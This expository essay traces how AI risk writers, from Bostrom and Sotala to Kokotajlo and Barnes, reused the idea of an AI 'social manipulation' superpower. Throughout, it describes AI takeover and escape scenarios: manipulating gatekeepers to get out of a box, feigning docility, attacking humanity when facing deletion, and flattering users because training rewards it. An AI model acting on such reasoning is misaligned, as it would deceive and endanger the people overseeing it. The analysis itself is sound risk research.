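# How AI risk research reused and revised Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower

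## What Bostrom meant by social manipulation

In writing about AI risk, social manipulation is an AI system's ability to model, persuade and manipulate people to achieve some larger goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this ability in *Superintelligence* (2014) and listed it among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. Over the following decade, researchers, AI companies and expert panels reused and revised the idea in takeover scenarios, lists of dangerous capabilities and company safety rules.

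The list of superpowers comes from the book's sixth chapter, which opens with a supposition. A superintelligence (roughly, a mind far better than any human's at nearly everything) comes into being as software and for some reason wants to control the world. Could it? Bostrom first considers putting a number on such a mind and gives up on it. If someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what it could actually do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions and little else. So he lists tasks that matter strategically and asks whether a system has the skills to succeed at them. A system that "sufficiently excels" at one of the tasks has the corresponding superpower, and a full superintelligence would have all six. (The engineer Eric Drexler later criticised this notion of superpowers.)

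| Superpower | Skills | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals, overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Social and psychological modelling, manipulation, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit human support, talk its way out of confinement, move states and organisations |
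| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Take computing power, money or infrastructure, escape confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Build weapons, surveillance systems or space colonies |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | Buy influence, services and hardware |

To compare later versions of the social manipulation row with the original, we can ask what the category contains, who does the manipulating, who the target is, and how strong the ability must be. Bostrom answers all four questions, but in different places and not always consistently.

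### What the category contains

Bostrom lists the skills in the row but does not define each one. Modelling presumably means working out what a person or group believes, wants and is likely to do, and the other skills are ways of acting on that knowledge.

Bostrom does not distinguish between convincing people with good reasons and tricking them. In a later chapter, on controlling a superintelligence, he considers an AI that can "persuade or trick" the person guarding it, and treats the two as the same failure. That makes sense for his question, because if the guard lets the AI out, it hardly matters for security whether the AI's argument was sound. The distinction would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the guard had been wronged, or who wanted to forbid one kind of influence and permit the other.

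The boundaries between social manipulation and the neighbouring rows are also loose. An AI that pretends to be docile while it prepares a takeover is deceiving people, but Bostrom describes this pretence as part of a plan the AI makes with its strategizing superpower. Buying influence belongs under economic productivity. Some manipulation involves no rhetoric. Bostrom suggests that an AI that expects its makers to examine it after a shutdown could "malfunction" in whatever way makes them most likely to switch it on again, but he does not say which superpower this would take.

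### Who manipulates

In every use the table gives for social manipulation, the AI manipulates people for its own ends. Bostrom also says that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to permit complete world domination. But he thinks the system itself would hold the more immediate power, and that it might assert itself against its builders as well as everyone else. He calls this a point of paramount importance, and the takeover scenario that follows is about a system acting alone.

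Much of the later literature sorts harms by this difference. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for harmful ends. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of objectives that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a million individually written messages persuade a country's voters to abolish its courts. If a party leader ordered the campaign, that is misuse. If a company built the system to raise turnout, and the system started the campaign because abolishing the courts served an objective nobody meant to give it, that is misalignment. The two cases may involve the same persuasive skill, but they need different remedies, because controlling who may use a system doesn't stop the system from acting on its own.

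*Superintelligence* describes a case of mass persuasion under human direction in the chapter before the one on superpowers. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead technologically that it could get other nations to disarm voluntarily, by persuading most of their populations with a superbly designed propaganda campaign for global unity. He does not present this as misuse, and he finds it unclear whether there would be even a cogent moral objection if the campaigners meant to benefit everybody, for instance by replacing arms races with a fair and representative world government. Readers who think people have a right not to be persuaded in this way, whatever the purpose, will find the passage too permissive. It is consistent with the rest of his discussion, which treats persuasion as a source of power and its legitimacy as a separate question.

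### Who the target is

The target Bostrom discusses most closely is the gatekeeper, the person who reads the output of a boxed AI. Boxing is his term for keeping an AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world. The programmers are the gatekeepers during development, and the system's owner may take over later. "Human beings are not secure systems", Bostrom writes, least of all against a superintelligent persuader. He considers restricting the AI to a slow, text-only channel, which would deprive it of emotive sounds and images and of tricks such as flashing patterns that induce a trance. Developers could also limit it to answering yes or no. He thinks such measures might help but that none guarantees safety.

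Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases: researchers build an early AI that can improve itself, it improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts in the open. The AI uses social manipulation in the secret phase. It might persuade its gatekeepers to give it access to an internet port, and then persuade collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands". Bostrom thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to help the AI reach the point where it can build its own machines.

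Bostrom gives much less attention to states and organisations, the third kind of target in the table. He mentions that a superintelligence might gain power by hijacking political processes or biasing the flow of information, but adds that these routes may be needlessly slow for a system that could build its own infrastructure at the molecular scale. So the manipulation that matters most to the 2014 scenario happens in private, between a machine and a handful of people, perhaps only one. Readers familiar with present-day worries about elections and propaganda may expect the opposite emphasis.

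### How strong the ability must be

Near the end of the chapter, Bostrom explains that "superpower" is a relative term, and he applies two standards to the six superpowers. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, an agent's skill must be high compared with that of other agents, such as strategic rivals, "influence targets" or computer security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the agent's capabilities must substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilisation combined.

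The two standards are easily confused. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, applies the "combined capabilities" test to all six superpowers. For social manipulation, this means an AI would have to be better at influencing people than all the world's political parties, advertisers, preachers and intelligence services combined. The book's wording sets a much lower bar, since the AI only has to be far better at it than the agents it is dealing with, such as a tired engineer on a night shift.

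Bostrom says it follows from his definition that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. This is true if the test compares an agent's capability with the combined capability of everyone else. Let *A* and *B* be the capabilities of two agents and *R* those of everybody else, and suppose that capabilities add up. If *A* > *B* + *R* and *B* > *A* + *R*, then adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2*R*, which is impossible. The argument does not carry over to manipulation, because two systems could both be vastly more skilled than the same guard. In an endnote, Bostrom loosens the claim, allowing that it may sometimes be useful to speak of two AIs as each having a superpower, relative to a "field of action" that includes all of human civilisation but excludes the other AI. That seems the better way to read the social manipulation row.

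It is also somewhat unclear which of the target's skills to compare. The relevant one is presumably resistance to influence, since a guard can be bad at persuading others and still be very hard to persuade. Bostrom offers no way to measure this resistance and doesn't estimate how far above a person a system would have to be.

One of Bostrom's examples requires manipulation, but not superhuman persuasion. He retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI works out how to design proteins that assemble into tiny machines. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise DNA to order, then finds somebody online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms a primitive nanosystem, which the AI uses to build better ones. Bostrom notes that the AI uses only the technology research superpower here. Finding a gullible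 internet user and talking that person through some simple instructions takes ordinary human ability, which people all over the world demonstrate every day.

One objection challenges the premise behind all six superpowers. Bostrom argues that a slight expansion of mental faculties gave humans their dominance over other animals, so a much greater intelligence would probably be extremely powerful. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replies that the growth in brain size and complexity before humans was much larger and had no such effect on power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a beetle or a worm. Davis, who paraphrases this as the gap between a man and a mouse, asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Applied to manipulation, the worry would be that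 people are only so persuadable, and that a mind many times cleverer than a good salesman might be only somewhat better at persuasion. The chapter argues from the general advantages of machine minds and has no data on persuasion that could settle this.

### One superpower as a route to the others

Bostrom thought that a system need not start with all six superpowers, because it could use some of them, most clearly intelligence amplification, to acquire the rest. For example, a boxed AI might be brilliant at programming but hopeless with people, and unable to hack or talk its way out. It could redesign itself to gain the social skill it lacks, and then persuade its gatekeepers to set it free. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to answer the common picture of a superintelligence as a clever nerd with no feel for other people. He concedes that the picture may fit an early system, but argues that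 a machine that is good enough at improving itself can also develop empathy and political acumen.

Bostrom also says that strategizing and social manipulation together would be enough for an AI to obtain all the other superpowers, but he does not say this of social manipulation alone. He is unsure whether an AI could have some superpowers but lack others for any significant length of time, since building a machine with even one of them looks to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general machine intelligence. The lopsided systems he can imagine are a large collective of human-like minds that is productive but bad at strategy, and an engineering AI that designs molecular machines and does little else. His examples do not include a system that is superb at persuasion and otherwise unremarkable, so a writer who worries about such a system has to argue on other grounds that it is possible.

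### How a category can change

Later authors who borrow the social manipulation row can change it in several ways, and readers can easily miss a change when the words stay the same.

An author who reuses Bostrom's category might narrow, split or relabel it. A test that measures only whether a chatbot's essay shifts readers' opinions on a policy narrows the category to persuasion, leaving out the modelling of a particular guard and the recruitment of accomplices. Splitting keeps the contents but divides them among several categories. For example, a list of dangers could have separate entries for lying and political planning, and a system might reach a worrying level in only one of them. Relabelling could change "social manipulation" to "influence" and keep the same description. In practice, a new label will often change the contents somewhat too, because words like "persuasion" and "manipulation"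 carry different judgements.

The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* lowers the threshold by claiming that AI needs less persuasive skill to pose the same danger. It cites the almost one billion people whom AI companies can reach through chat interfaces, and human weaknesses that existing AI seems unusually able to exploit. It also predicts that AI systems will give vast leverage to "any power-seeking entity that controls them", which could describe a human ruler as well as a machine.

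## Sotala: manipulation as a crucial capability and a means of escape

Kaj Sotala had earlier lowered the threshold for catastrophic AI risk in a different way. His book chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" (2018), published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), keeps Bostrom's term "social manipulation", but he asks how dangerous an AI could be with that ability and few others, and how much harm would count as a catastrophe.

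Sotala was answering a common criticism of AI risk scenarios. These scenarios usually describe a chain of events in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most kinds of thinking that people can), and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world. A critic who finds one weak link may conclude that the whole argument has failed. Sotala began his reply in a series of blog posts two years before the chapter. The first, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), described four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Three involve a sudden jump in power, and in the fourth people gradually hand over work to machines. The chapter includes a route missing from that post, for an AI that is merely very good at one dangerous thing.

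### Only the abilities a catastrophe requires

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, his own summary of the chapter, Sotala reduces Bostrom's argument to two steps: an AGI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. He points out that superintelligence matters here only because it is assumed to include the mental abilities that a takeover requires, which he calls crucial capabilities. An AGI with only those abilities might be hopeless at chemistry and at designing better AI, but it would be just as able to take over. People watching for a superintelligence might miss this "dumb" AGI, as he calls it.

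Sotala can use the same reasoning to answer people who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. He can agree that it does, because an AI would only need to excel in the few dimensions that matter for doing harm.

Sotala discusses three crucial capabilities, biowarfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and says that others no doubt exist. He picked these because an AI could use them to inflict major damage. Bostrom instead looked for skills that would help an AI gain control, so his list included earning money and doing research. Sotala doesn't list either as a crucial capability, and he discusses intelligence amplification elsewhere in his chapter, as one of the ways an AI's general abilities might take off.

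In the chapter, Sotala describes the crucial capability of social manipulation as convincing enough people to do what the AI wants, and adds that one person might be enough if that person were, say, a head of state. Bostrom also thought that a single accomplice might be enough, but he had in mind somebody who would carry out physical tasks for an AI that was brilliant at engineering. A head of state is useful because the office comes with control over the state's existing weapons, so the AI would not need to invent any.

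This is part of a broader point that catastrophic harm probably doesn't take superhuman ability. Sotala writes that American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably already kill most of humanity, and that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme could produce roughly 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks the values of the people in key positions have kept these weapons from causing such a disaster. He does not spell out what this implies for manipulation, but if the values of a few officials prevent a catastrophe, an AI that can change what those officials want or believe could weaken that safeguard.

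One crucial capability can also help an AI acquire another. A manipulative AI could find collaborators with expertise in biology or hacking, and an AI skilled at hacking could steal compromising information for blackmail. Bostrom doubted that a machine could have one superpower for long without the rest, but Sotala thinks crucial capabilities could appear at any point between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and superintelligence.

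Sotala's evidence that machines might become good manipulators is thin. He cites Youyou and colleagues (2015), who found that a program using people's Facebook "likes" judged their personalities more accurately than their friends did, and Kosinski and colleagues (2013), who used likes to predict private traits such as sexual orientation. He also mentions press reports that the marketing firm Cambridge Analytica played a significant part in the 2016 American election and British referendum on EU membership, but leaves open whether they are true. The two studies are about modelling people, which is only one of the skills in Bostrom's category. Knowing that somebody is anxious or devout may help a persuader, but talking a president into a war would take far more than that.

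### Two places in one table

The table of alternatives in Sotala's summary lists social manipulation twice, once as a source of capability, along with biowarfare and cyberwarfare, and once as a way for an AI to escape confinement, along with technical weakness. The comparison below explains what each entry involves.

| | As a source of capability | As a way of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Likely target | Enough people to do the AI's will, or one head of state | The people who keep the AI confined |
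| Result of success | The AI can cause a catastrophe | The AI can act in the outside world |
| Alternatives to manipulation | A biological or cyber attack, among others | A technical flaw, or voluntary release |

Bostrom put these uses in a single row, along with recruiting supporters and moving states. Separating them is useful because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A guard at an AI laboratory may have had training in how AIs manipulate people, while a minister who asks a chatbot for advice may have had none. But the AI may have months to talk to the guard and only an hour with the minister.

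Manipulation as a crucial capability and manipulation as a means of escape also call for different remedies. Limiting a boxed AI to short text answers might protect its guard, but it wouldn't help with a system whose owner has already connected it to the internet to talk to millions of customers. That system has no confinement to escape, so we would only need to worry about manipulation as a crucial capability.

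The chapter discusses escape only briefly. Sotala reports the common view that a sufficiently intelligent AI would escape either through social engineering, tricking people into helping it past security, or by exploiting flaws in the physical safeguards. He notes that other writers are very cautious about claiming that anyone could hold a mind much smarter than ours against its will. He thinks careful design might still work if it gave the AI a motive to stay confined and added external safeguards to monitor it.

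### How much harm is enough

Sotala thinks that Bostrom's standard, a decisive strategic advantage, is stronger than the argument needs. He imagines an AI that attacks human civilisation, destroys humanity or a large part of it, and is destroyed in the process. The AI never dominates the world, so it had no decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition, but it would be hard to deny that the outcome was a catastrophe.

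Sotala therefore introduces a weaker standard, the major strategic advantage, defined as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Following Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), he counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths.

This lower bar covers many more systems. An AI has to defeat every serious opponent and then stay in power to dominate the world, but it may only have to succeed once to kill ten million people, even if it loses afterwards. An AI that could persuade the leader of a nuclear state to start a war, but did not know how to run a country or rebuild a power station, would hardly count as a threat under Bostrom's standard. It would be a major danger under Sotala's, because its one skill is enough to cause the harm in question.

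One argument for planning around the higher standard anyway is that precautions that could handle an AI capable of world domination would most likely handle a weaker one too. Sotala accepts that this is reasonable in many ways but sees two problems. First, people who come to think world domination extremely unlikely may decide that most AI safety work is irrelevant. Second, some defences might prevent domination but not catastrophe. For instance, spreading a government's functions over many sites would make them harder to seize but wouldn't stop an engineered plague.

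A smaller disaster could also lead to a larger one. If an AI killed tens of millions of people before somebody shut it down, the damage to institutions might make it harder for countries to coordinate and plan ahead. The next AI project to go wrong might then cause much more harm.

The lower bar also affects when an AI would turn against people. In Bostrom's story it waits until it can win outright. Sotala uses a simple model from Shulman (2010) to show why it might not wait. Let *P* be the AI's estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, and let EU stand for expected utility, the value the AI places on an outcome. A rational AI attacks if

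*P* × EU(success) + (1 − *P*) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

As long as the AI prefers success to failure, this is the same as

*P* > [EU(cooperation) − EU(failure)] / [EU(success) − EU(failure)].

Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 60 (these numbers are invented). It attacks only if it puts its chance of success above 60%. But if it expects its developers to delete it soon, cooperation might be worth only 5, and it would attack at any chance above 5%. Fear of a rival can have a similar effect. In one of Sotala's example scenarios, "The wars of the desperate AIs", several systems with modest abilities turn on humanity despite poor odds, because each expects its odds to worsen once another AI acts.

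Manipulation can also lower the threshold. Sotala says that an AI with only a major advantage might risk hostile action if it had allies who would protect it from retaliation, and he refers to social manipulation when making this point. In the model, such allies make failure less bad for the AI. With the first set of values, raising the value of failure from 0 to 40 lowers the threshold from 60% to 20/60, or about 33%. So an AI might use manipulation for protection, which differs from both uses in his table.

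### Adding up the routes

Sotala called his scenarios disjunctive, a term from logic for statements of the form "A or B or C". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts disjunctive models with conjunctive ones, such as Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, in which disaster requires several conditions to hold together and so can't be more probable than any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as each of them.

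Sotala does not put probabilities on his routes, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that biowarfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation each give an AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the three are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 27.1%. If a critic then proves that the biowarfare route is impossible, the total falls only to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so refuting one scenario leaves much of the risk in place.

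However, the total depends heavily on the three routes being independent. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance of a catastrophe is just 10%, and if they are strongly but imperfectly correlated, it is somewhat higher. Sotala says that one crucial capability can help an AI gain another, which is a reason to expect correlation.

A longer list of routes also adds little if they all need the same unlikely condition. Suppose no route works unless the AI has goals that conflict with human welfare, which has a 12.5% chance, and that an AI with such goals has an independent 80% chance of succeeding by each route. Each route still has a 10% chance overall (0.125 × 0.8), but the total chance that at least one of three routes succeeds is 0.125 × (1 − 0.2³) = 12.4%. If the routes were fully independent, a fourth would raise the total from 27.1% to 34.4%. Here it adds less than a tenth of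 a percentage point, and no number of extra routes could raise the total above 12.5%.

Sotala explains that most arguments for AI risk combine the capability claim that an AI could become able to do serious harm with the value claim that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. He builds on a model by Barrett and Baum (2017), in which a catastrophe requires both dangerous capability and unsafe action. His list of routes expands the capability claim, and he leaves a full analysis of the value claim outside the chapter. Someone confident that advanced AIs would share human values could therefore accept every one of his routes and still expect no catastrophe. The list is a good answer to a critic who rejects only one scenario, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

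Sotala does give some reasons to think conflict would not be so rare. An AI whose goals included some concern for human welfare might still attack if it expected people to stop it from pursuing its goals. And if many groups build AIs, each new system is another chance for something to go wrong. He notes that defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. Several AIs could help defend against one another, but he thinks this works only if enough of them have values close to ours.

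Social manipulation is listed both as a crucial capability and as a means of escape. These entries can't be added together like alternative routes, because an AI that starts in confinement needs both a way out and a way to do damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of talking its way past its guards and a 10% chance of talking a leader into a war. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. But an AI that can do one can probably do the other, since they draw on much the same skill, so the real figure would be closer to 10%. Correlation between necessary steps raises the total risk, whereas correlation between alternative routes lowers it. An ability that serves several steps is therefore especially worrying. Hacking may be another such ability, since a system that can attack a power grid may also be able to find a technical weakness in its own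 confinement.

### Why the dangerous level is not fixed

Sotala suggests that researchers ask what level of a crucial capability would make an AGI dangerous, but warns that the answer depends heavily on context. For example, the level of offensive biological capability that poses a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against biological attack. He doesn't say how persuasive an AI would have to be to pose such a risk.

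The same should hold for manipulation, although Sotala does not work out this case. Bostrom compared the AI's skill with that of the agents it is trying to influence. On Sotala's approach, we would also have to consider the rules and institutions around those agents. An AI that can deceive one official is more dangerous in a country where that official can order an attack alone than in one where three officials must check the facts separately and then agree. Society could therefore become safer by improving its defences, or more vulnerable by weakening them, even if the AI did not change.

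### AIs that nobody has to trick

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI has to persuade a gatekeeper who wants to keep it contained. In the chapter, Sotala describes several situations in which people let an AI out because they want to. He had already devoted a post in the *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* series to how AIs might gain the power to act autonomously (Sotala 2016).

Money and competition are the most ordinary reasons to remove human supervisors. A company that does so may work faster and spend less on salaries, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Sotala cites algorithmic trading as an example of how much risk companies will tolerate. Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software, yet firms kept trusting such systems with enormous sums. He sees a similar pressure in the armed forces, where the United States was hoping to move from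 weapons that wait for a human order to weapons that a human only supervises.

Other people might release an AI to commit crimes or terrorism, or because they believed confining it was morally wrong. Its developers might release it because they were confident that it was too weak to do harm or that it shared their values. A person facing death or defeat in war might let out even a dangerous AI, reasoning that a small chance of rescue was better than none.

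None of this requires the AI to manipulate anyone. Even a guard who could resist any argument couldn't prevent a release that his employer had chosen. But the line between voluntary release and manipulation is not always clear. Suppose an AI pretends to have good values, and its developers release it because they are convinced. Sotala's table has one entry for release due to confidence in the AI's values and another for escape by social manipulation, and this case seems to belong under both. The distinction matters to developers because honest overconfidence calls for better testing, while deception by the AI may make the tests themselves unreliable.

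An AI could even gain control without leaving confinement. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. He compares this to bureaucrats who follow procedure exactly because they fear blame for using their own judgement. People follow the AI's advice because of its record and their own incentives, and it may never say anything misleading.

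In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala told a reader that he assumed there were ways to reduce these risks but found it hard to know what they might be. He suggested that regulation might help if many corporations were using early AGI systems to run their daily business, but that it would address only that scenario and would have to get many details right.

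### Another way to sort the same dangers

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, cover much of the same ground but don't give manipulation its own category. They sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, from narrow AI to a mature AI that has taken over the world, and by whose agency is involved: a human who makes a mistake or wants to do harm, the AI itself, several competing agents, or nobody. They chose these dimensions because an AI's power roughly indicates how much time people have to prepare, and knowing whose agency is involved shows where to aim prevention.

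Manipulation appears within their scenarios instead. A computer virus with narrow AI could read somebody's email and write a message that seems to continue an existing conversation. Viruses might also blackmail people, and cyber warfare that affects elections might lead to civil wars. Much later in the development of AI, a confined system could give advice that looks helpful but eventually leads to its release, or falsely predict a disaster and demand its freedom to prevent it. People might build the virus as a weapon, while the confined AI acts for itself, so a single category for manipulation would have combined cases that need different kinds of prevention.

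Like Sotala, Turchin and Denkenberger take seriously an AI with only one outstanding skill. They say a narrow AI with no general intelligence could be superhuman at writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. But they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, and they doubt that a narrow AI virus would cause an extinction-level disaster if it affected only one area, such as military systems or civilian infrastructure. Sotala could agree and still call the virus a catastrophic risk, because ten million deaths would be enough to count as a catastrophe under his definition.

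## Kokotajlo and Barnes: persuasive technology without a scheming AI

Bostrom and Sotala mostly had in mind an AI that manipulates people to achieve its own goals. Daniel Kokotajlo's forum post *Persuasion Tools* (2020) instead considers software that is good at changing minds but has no plans of its own, and how people might use it to harm one another and themselves.

### Tools that people use on each other

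Kokotajlo gives six examples of persuasion tools and notes that most already exist in a weak form. An analyser tests messages on different audiences, as political campaigns and advertisers do now. A feeder chooses what people read, like a search engine or a news feed. A chatbot talks to the target directly. A coach follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next. The other two, drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that make a mind switch sides, are more speculative. He thinks such inputs might work on AIs but presumably not on humans.

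Advertisers, scammers and authoritarian governments are the obvious users of persuasive technology, but Kokotajlo was more interested in ideologies. Believers could use the technology on outsiders to win converts and on one another to prevent doubts. A large movement would have more money and data to improve its tools, so he expected a few ideologies to grow at the expense of the rest. When a reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, he agreed that he had perhaps stressed the wrong effect.

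Society would lose its "collective epistemology", roughly its shared ability to work out what is true. A society worse at noticing problems in general will also be worse at noticing problems with AI. Kokotajlo also thought that ideological strife could make war and revolution more likely. People might gradually lose their influence over the future, years before any AI took over.

He also set a much lower threshold than Bostrom, who suspected that a machine with even one superpower would need general intelligence. Kokotajlo thought that persuasion did not require this and that small improvements mattered. One of his examples was an analyser that helps a group's ideas spread at a 10% higher rate. If two movements start at the same size and one grows by 10% more than the other every year, it will be about 11 times as large after 25 years. This calculation assumes that nobody responds, but Kokotajlo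 expected defences to improve along with the tools and thought the overall decline would probably be gradual and modest. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

The post's subtitle is "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", and a reader asked Kokotajlo why he called this a takeover when humans would hold the power. He replied that the subtitle had been a mistake, but then partly defended it. He imagined people who, as a joke, program a persuasion tool to make its targets want paperclips, and then test it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it so that they won't change their minds. Humans do all the planning and fighting, but a machine is still making them reshape the world according to inhuman values. He didn't expect this to happen with paperclips, but he did expect people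 to use such tools on themselves to strengthen the beliefs they already held, which would make them both manipulator and target.

Another reader doubted that persuasion deserved special attention, since education and many other things also affect which values win arguments. This reader thought the important factor was how good people are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo answered that persuasion tools would especially favour the ideologies of those who control technology platforms. That seems right, but it makes the danger depend on who owns the platforms as well as on how persuasive the tools are.

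### Why training might favour persuasion

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes explained why persuasive systems might appear even if nobody set out to build them. Her report, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, starts with financial incentives. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and governments may spend tens of billions a year on propaganda, though Barnes found no reliable estimate of government spending. The entertainment industry also has reasons to develop realistic characters that people enjoy talking to, and those characters could promote products or political views.

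Persuasion is also easy to reward. Developers often train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher. To score persuasion, they only have to ask people what they think after a conversation, or see which of two adverts sells more. Barnes calculates that a developer with 100 million dollars could pay people 20 dollars an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI.

It is much harder to reward an AI for being right than for being convincing. A developer can ask anybody whether an explanation of a drug trial convinced them, but needs an expert to find out whether it was correct. So a company that trains its assistant on customers' ratings may end up with one that tells people what they want to hear. The assistant would reinforce its users' existing beliefs, including the mistaken ones, even though nobody at the company wanted to persuade anyone.

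From here Barnes reaches much the same fear as Kokotajlo. People want to preserve their ideologies and pass them on, but they often fail, even with their own children. Better persuasion would help them do both. And once people feared manipulation by other groups' AIs, they would have more reason to let their children hear only approved material. At worst, society might split into isolated groups that can't cooperate, or fall under a stable authoritarian government. Either way, it would be bad at handling dangerous technologies.

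None of the steps requires bad intentions. In one of Barnes's scenarios, technology companies respond to public anger about fake news by attaching automatic corrections to posts. They adjust the corrections based on how well these work on readers, and rely on official experts to decide what readers should believe. The companies build something very close to a persuasion machine while thinking they are fighting disinformation.

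All of this could happen before any AI seeks power. An AI can learn to persuade in conversations that last minutes or hours, whereas a chief executive's job involves plans that take months. Barnes thought developers might solve persuasion several years before the longer task. She described three levels of persuasive ability and estimated the chance that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Her estimates assumed about $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning, and she called the numbers "very made-up".

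| Level | What happens | Effect on about half of people | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Someone who knows the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like | They trust it more than other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | Someone spends months with an AI character tailored to them | It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
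| Assistant | Someone relies on an AI that gives accurate help with daily life | They trust its advice over their friends' on things they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

Only the first level needs extraordinary skill. A companion gets much of its influence from the time it spends with somebody. Barnes argues that friends and partners probably affect people's views far more than political campaigns do, but that no campaign can afford to give every voter a friend. AI could make this affordable without being more charming than a person.

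She thought the persuasion problem, considered separately from alignment, was maybe a tenth as large as more standard alignment failure. But she also thought the two overlapped, and that perhaps a quarter of the disasters that resemble alignment failure would involve persuasion on a societal scale, and almost all would involve some deception.

In a note at the top of the report, Barnes says that it focuses too much on whether dangerous persuasion will arrive before misaligned AI that can plan strategically. She suspects that the bigger risks may come after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense. For instance, a user might ask an AI for help staying loyal to a political leader. The AI has no hidden aims and does exactly what the user asks, but after some years the user may no longer be able to reconsider that loyalty. If this is the main danger, it matters much less which technology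 comes first, and the probabilities in the table don't measure the main risk.

### Objections to Barnes

Barnes herself gave reasons to doubt that people are easy to persuade. Humans have been manipulating one another for a very long time, so evolution has probably left few simple ways to control someone. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for such methods without much success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and canvassing seems to have small effects at best.

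Two readers of the report argued about whether advertising works. One said that marketers had long known which kinds of argument reliably sell things. The other replied that careful studies find tiny effects, and cited one that tracked whether 2.2 billion Google adverts led to purchases, sign-ups and similar responses. The first reader said he meant direct sales pitches, not brand advertising, but named no studies when asked. The dispute barely weakens Barnes's first step, because even if adverts hardly work, companies spend hundreds of billions on them and would presumably also pay for AI that hardly worked. It weakens her conclusion more, since all that investment would do little harm if people were very hard to persuade.

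Another reader accepted the danger but thought it didn't require chatbots as exotic as Barnes's. The reader imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective with existing techniques, and thought this would be enough for the ideologies with the best technology to spread and grow more dogmatic. On this view, society could be in serious trouble even if no AI met any of Barnes's three standards.

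The most troubling reply concerned philosophy. Anyone can say whether an argument about ethics convinced them, but philosophers don't agree on what makes such an argument correct, so hiring more experts would not give developers a training signal for correctness. This is a problem for several of Barnes's remedies, which depend on building truthful AI that can filter out manipulation. It also makes somewhat more concrete her worry about what happens after alignment, which her report mentions but does not develop.

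### Persuasion that nobody intended

In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside count any change an AI system makes to its users' beliefs as persuasion, whether or not anyone intended it. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google did not intend this and had only wanted him to find out whether the model used discriminatory language.

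The definition is so broad that it covers an AI correctly telling a traveller that the train leaves at nine, since this alters a belief. Persuasion in this sense is usually harmless. Burtell and Woodside attribute the danger to the combined effect of many persuasive systems and to who controls them.

Kokotajlo and Barnes expect persuasive power to move towards people with AI expertise, money or personal data. A ban on commercial use might also leave the technology to governments and criminals. They think influence could spread much faster than before, because chatbots could speak to millions of people at once and tailor the message to each, while older movements had to wait for converts to persuade others. Companion chatbots already held people's attention. The developers of Xiaoice, which began at Microsoft, designed it to prolong conversations. They reported an average of 23 turns per session,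 compared with nine in text conversations between humans.

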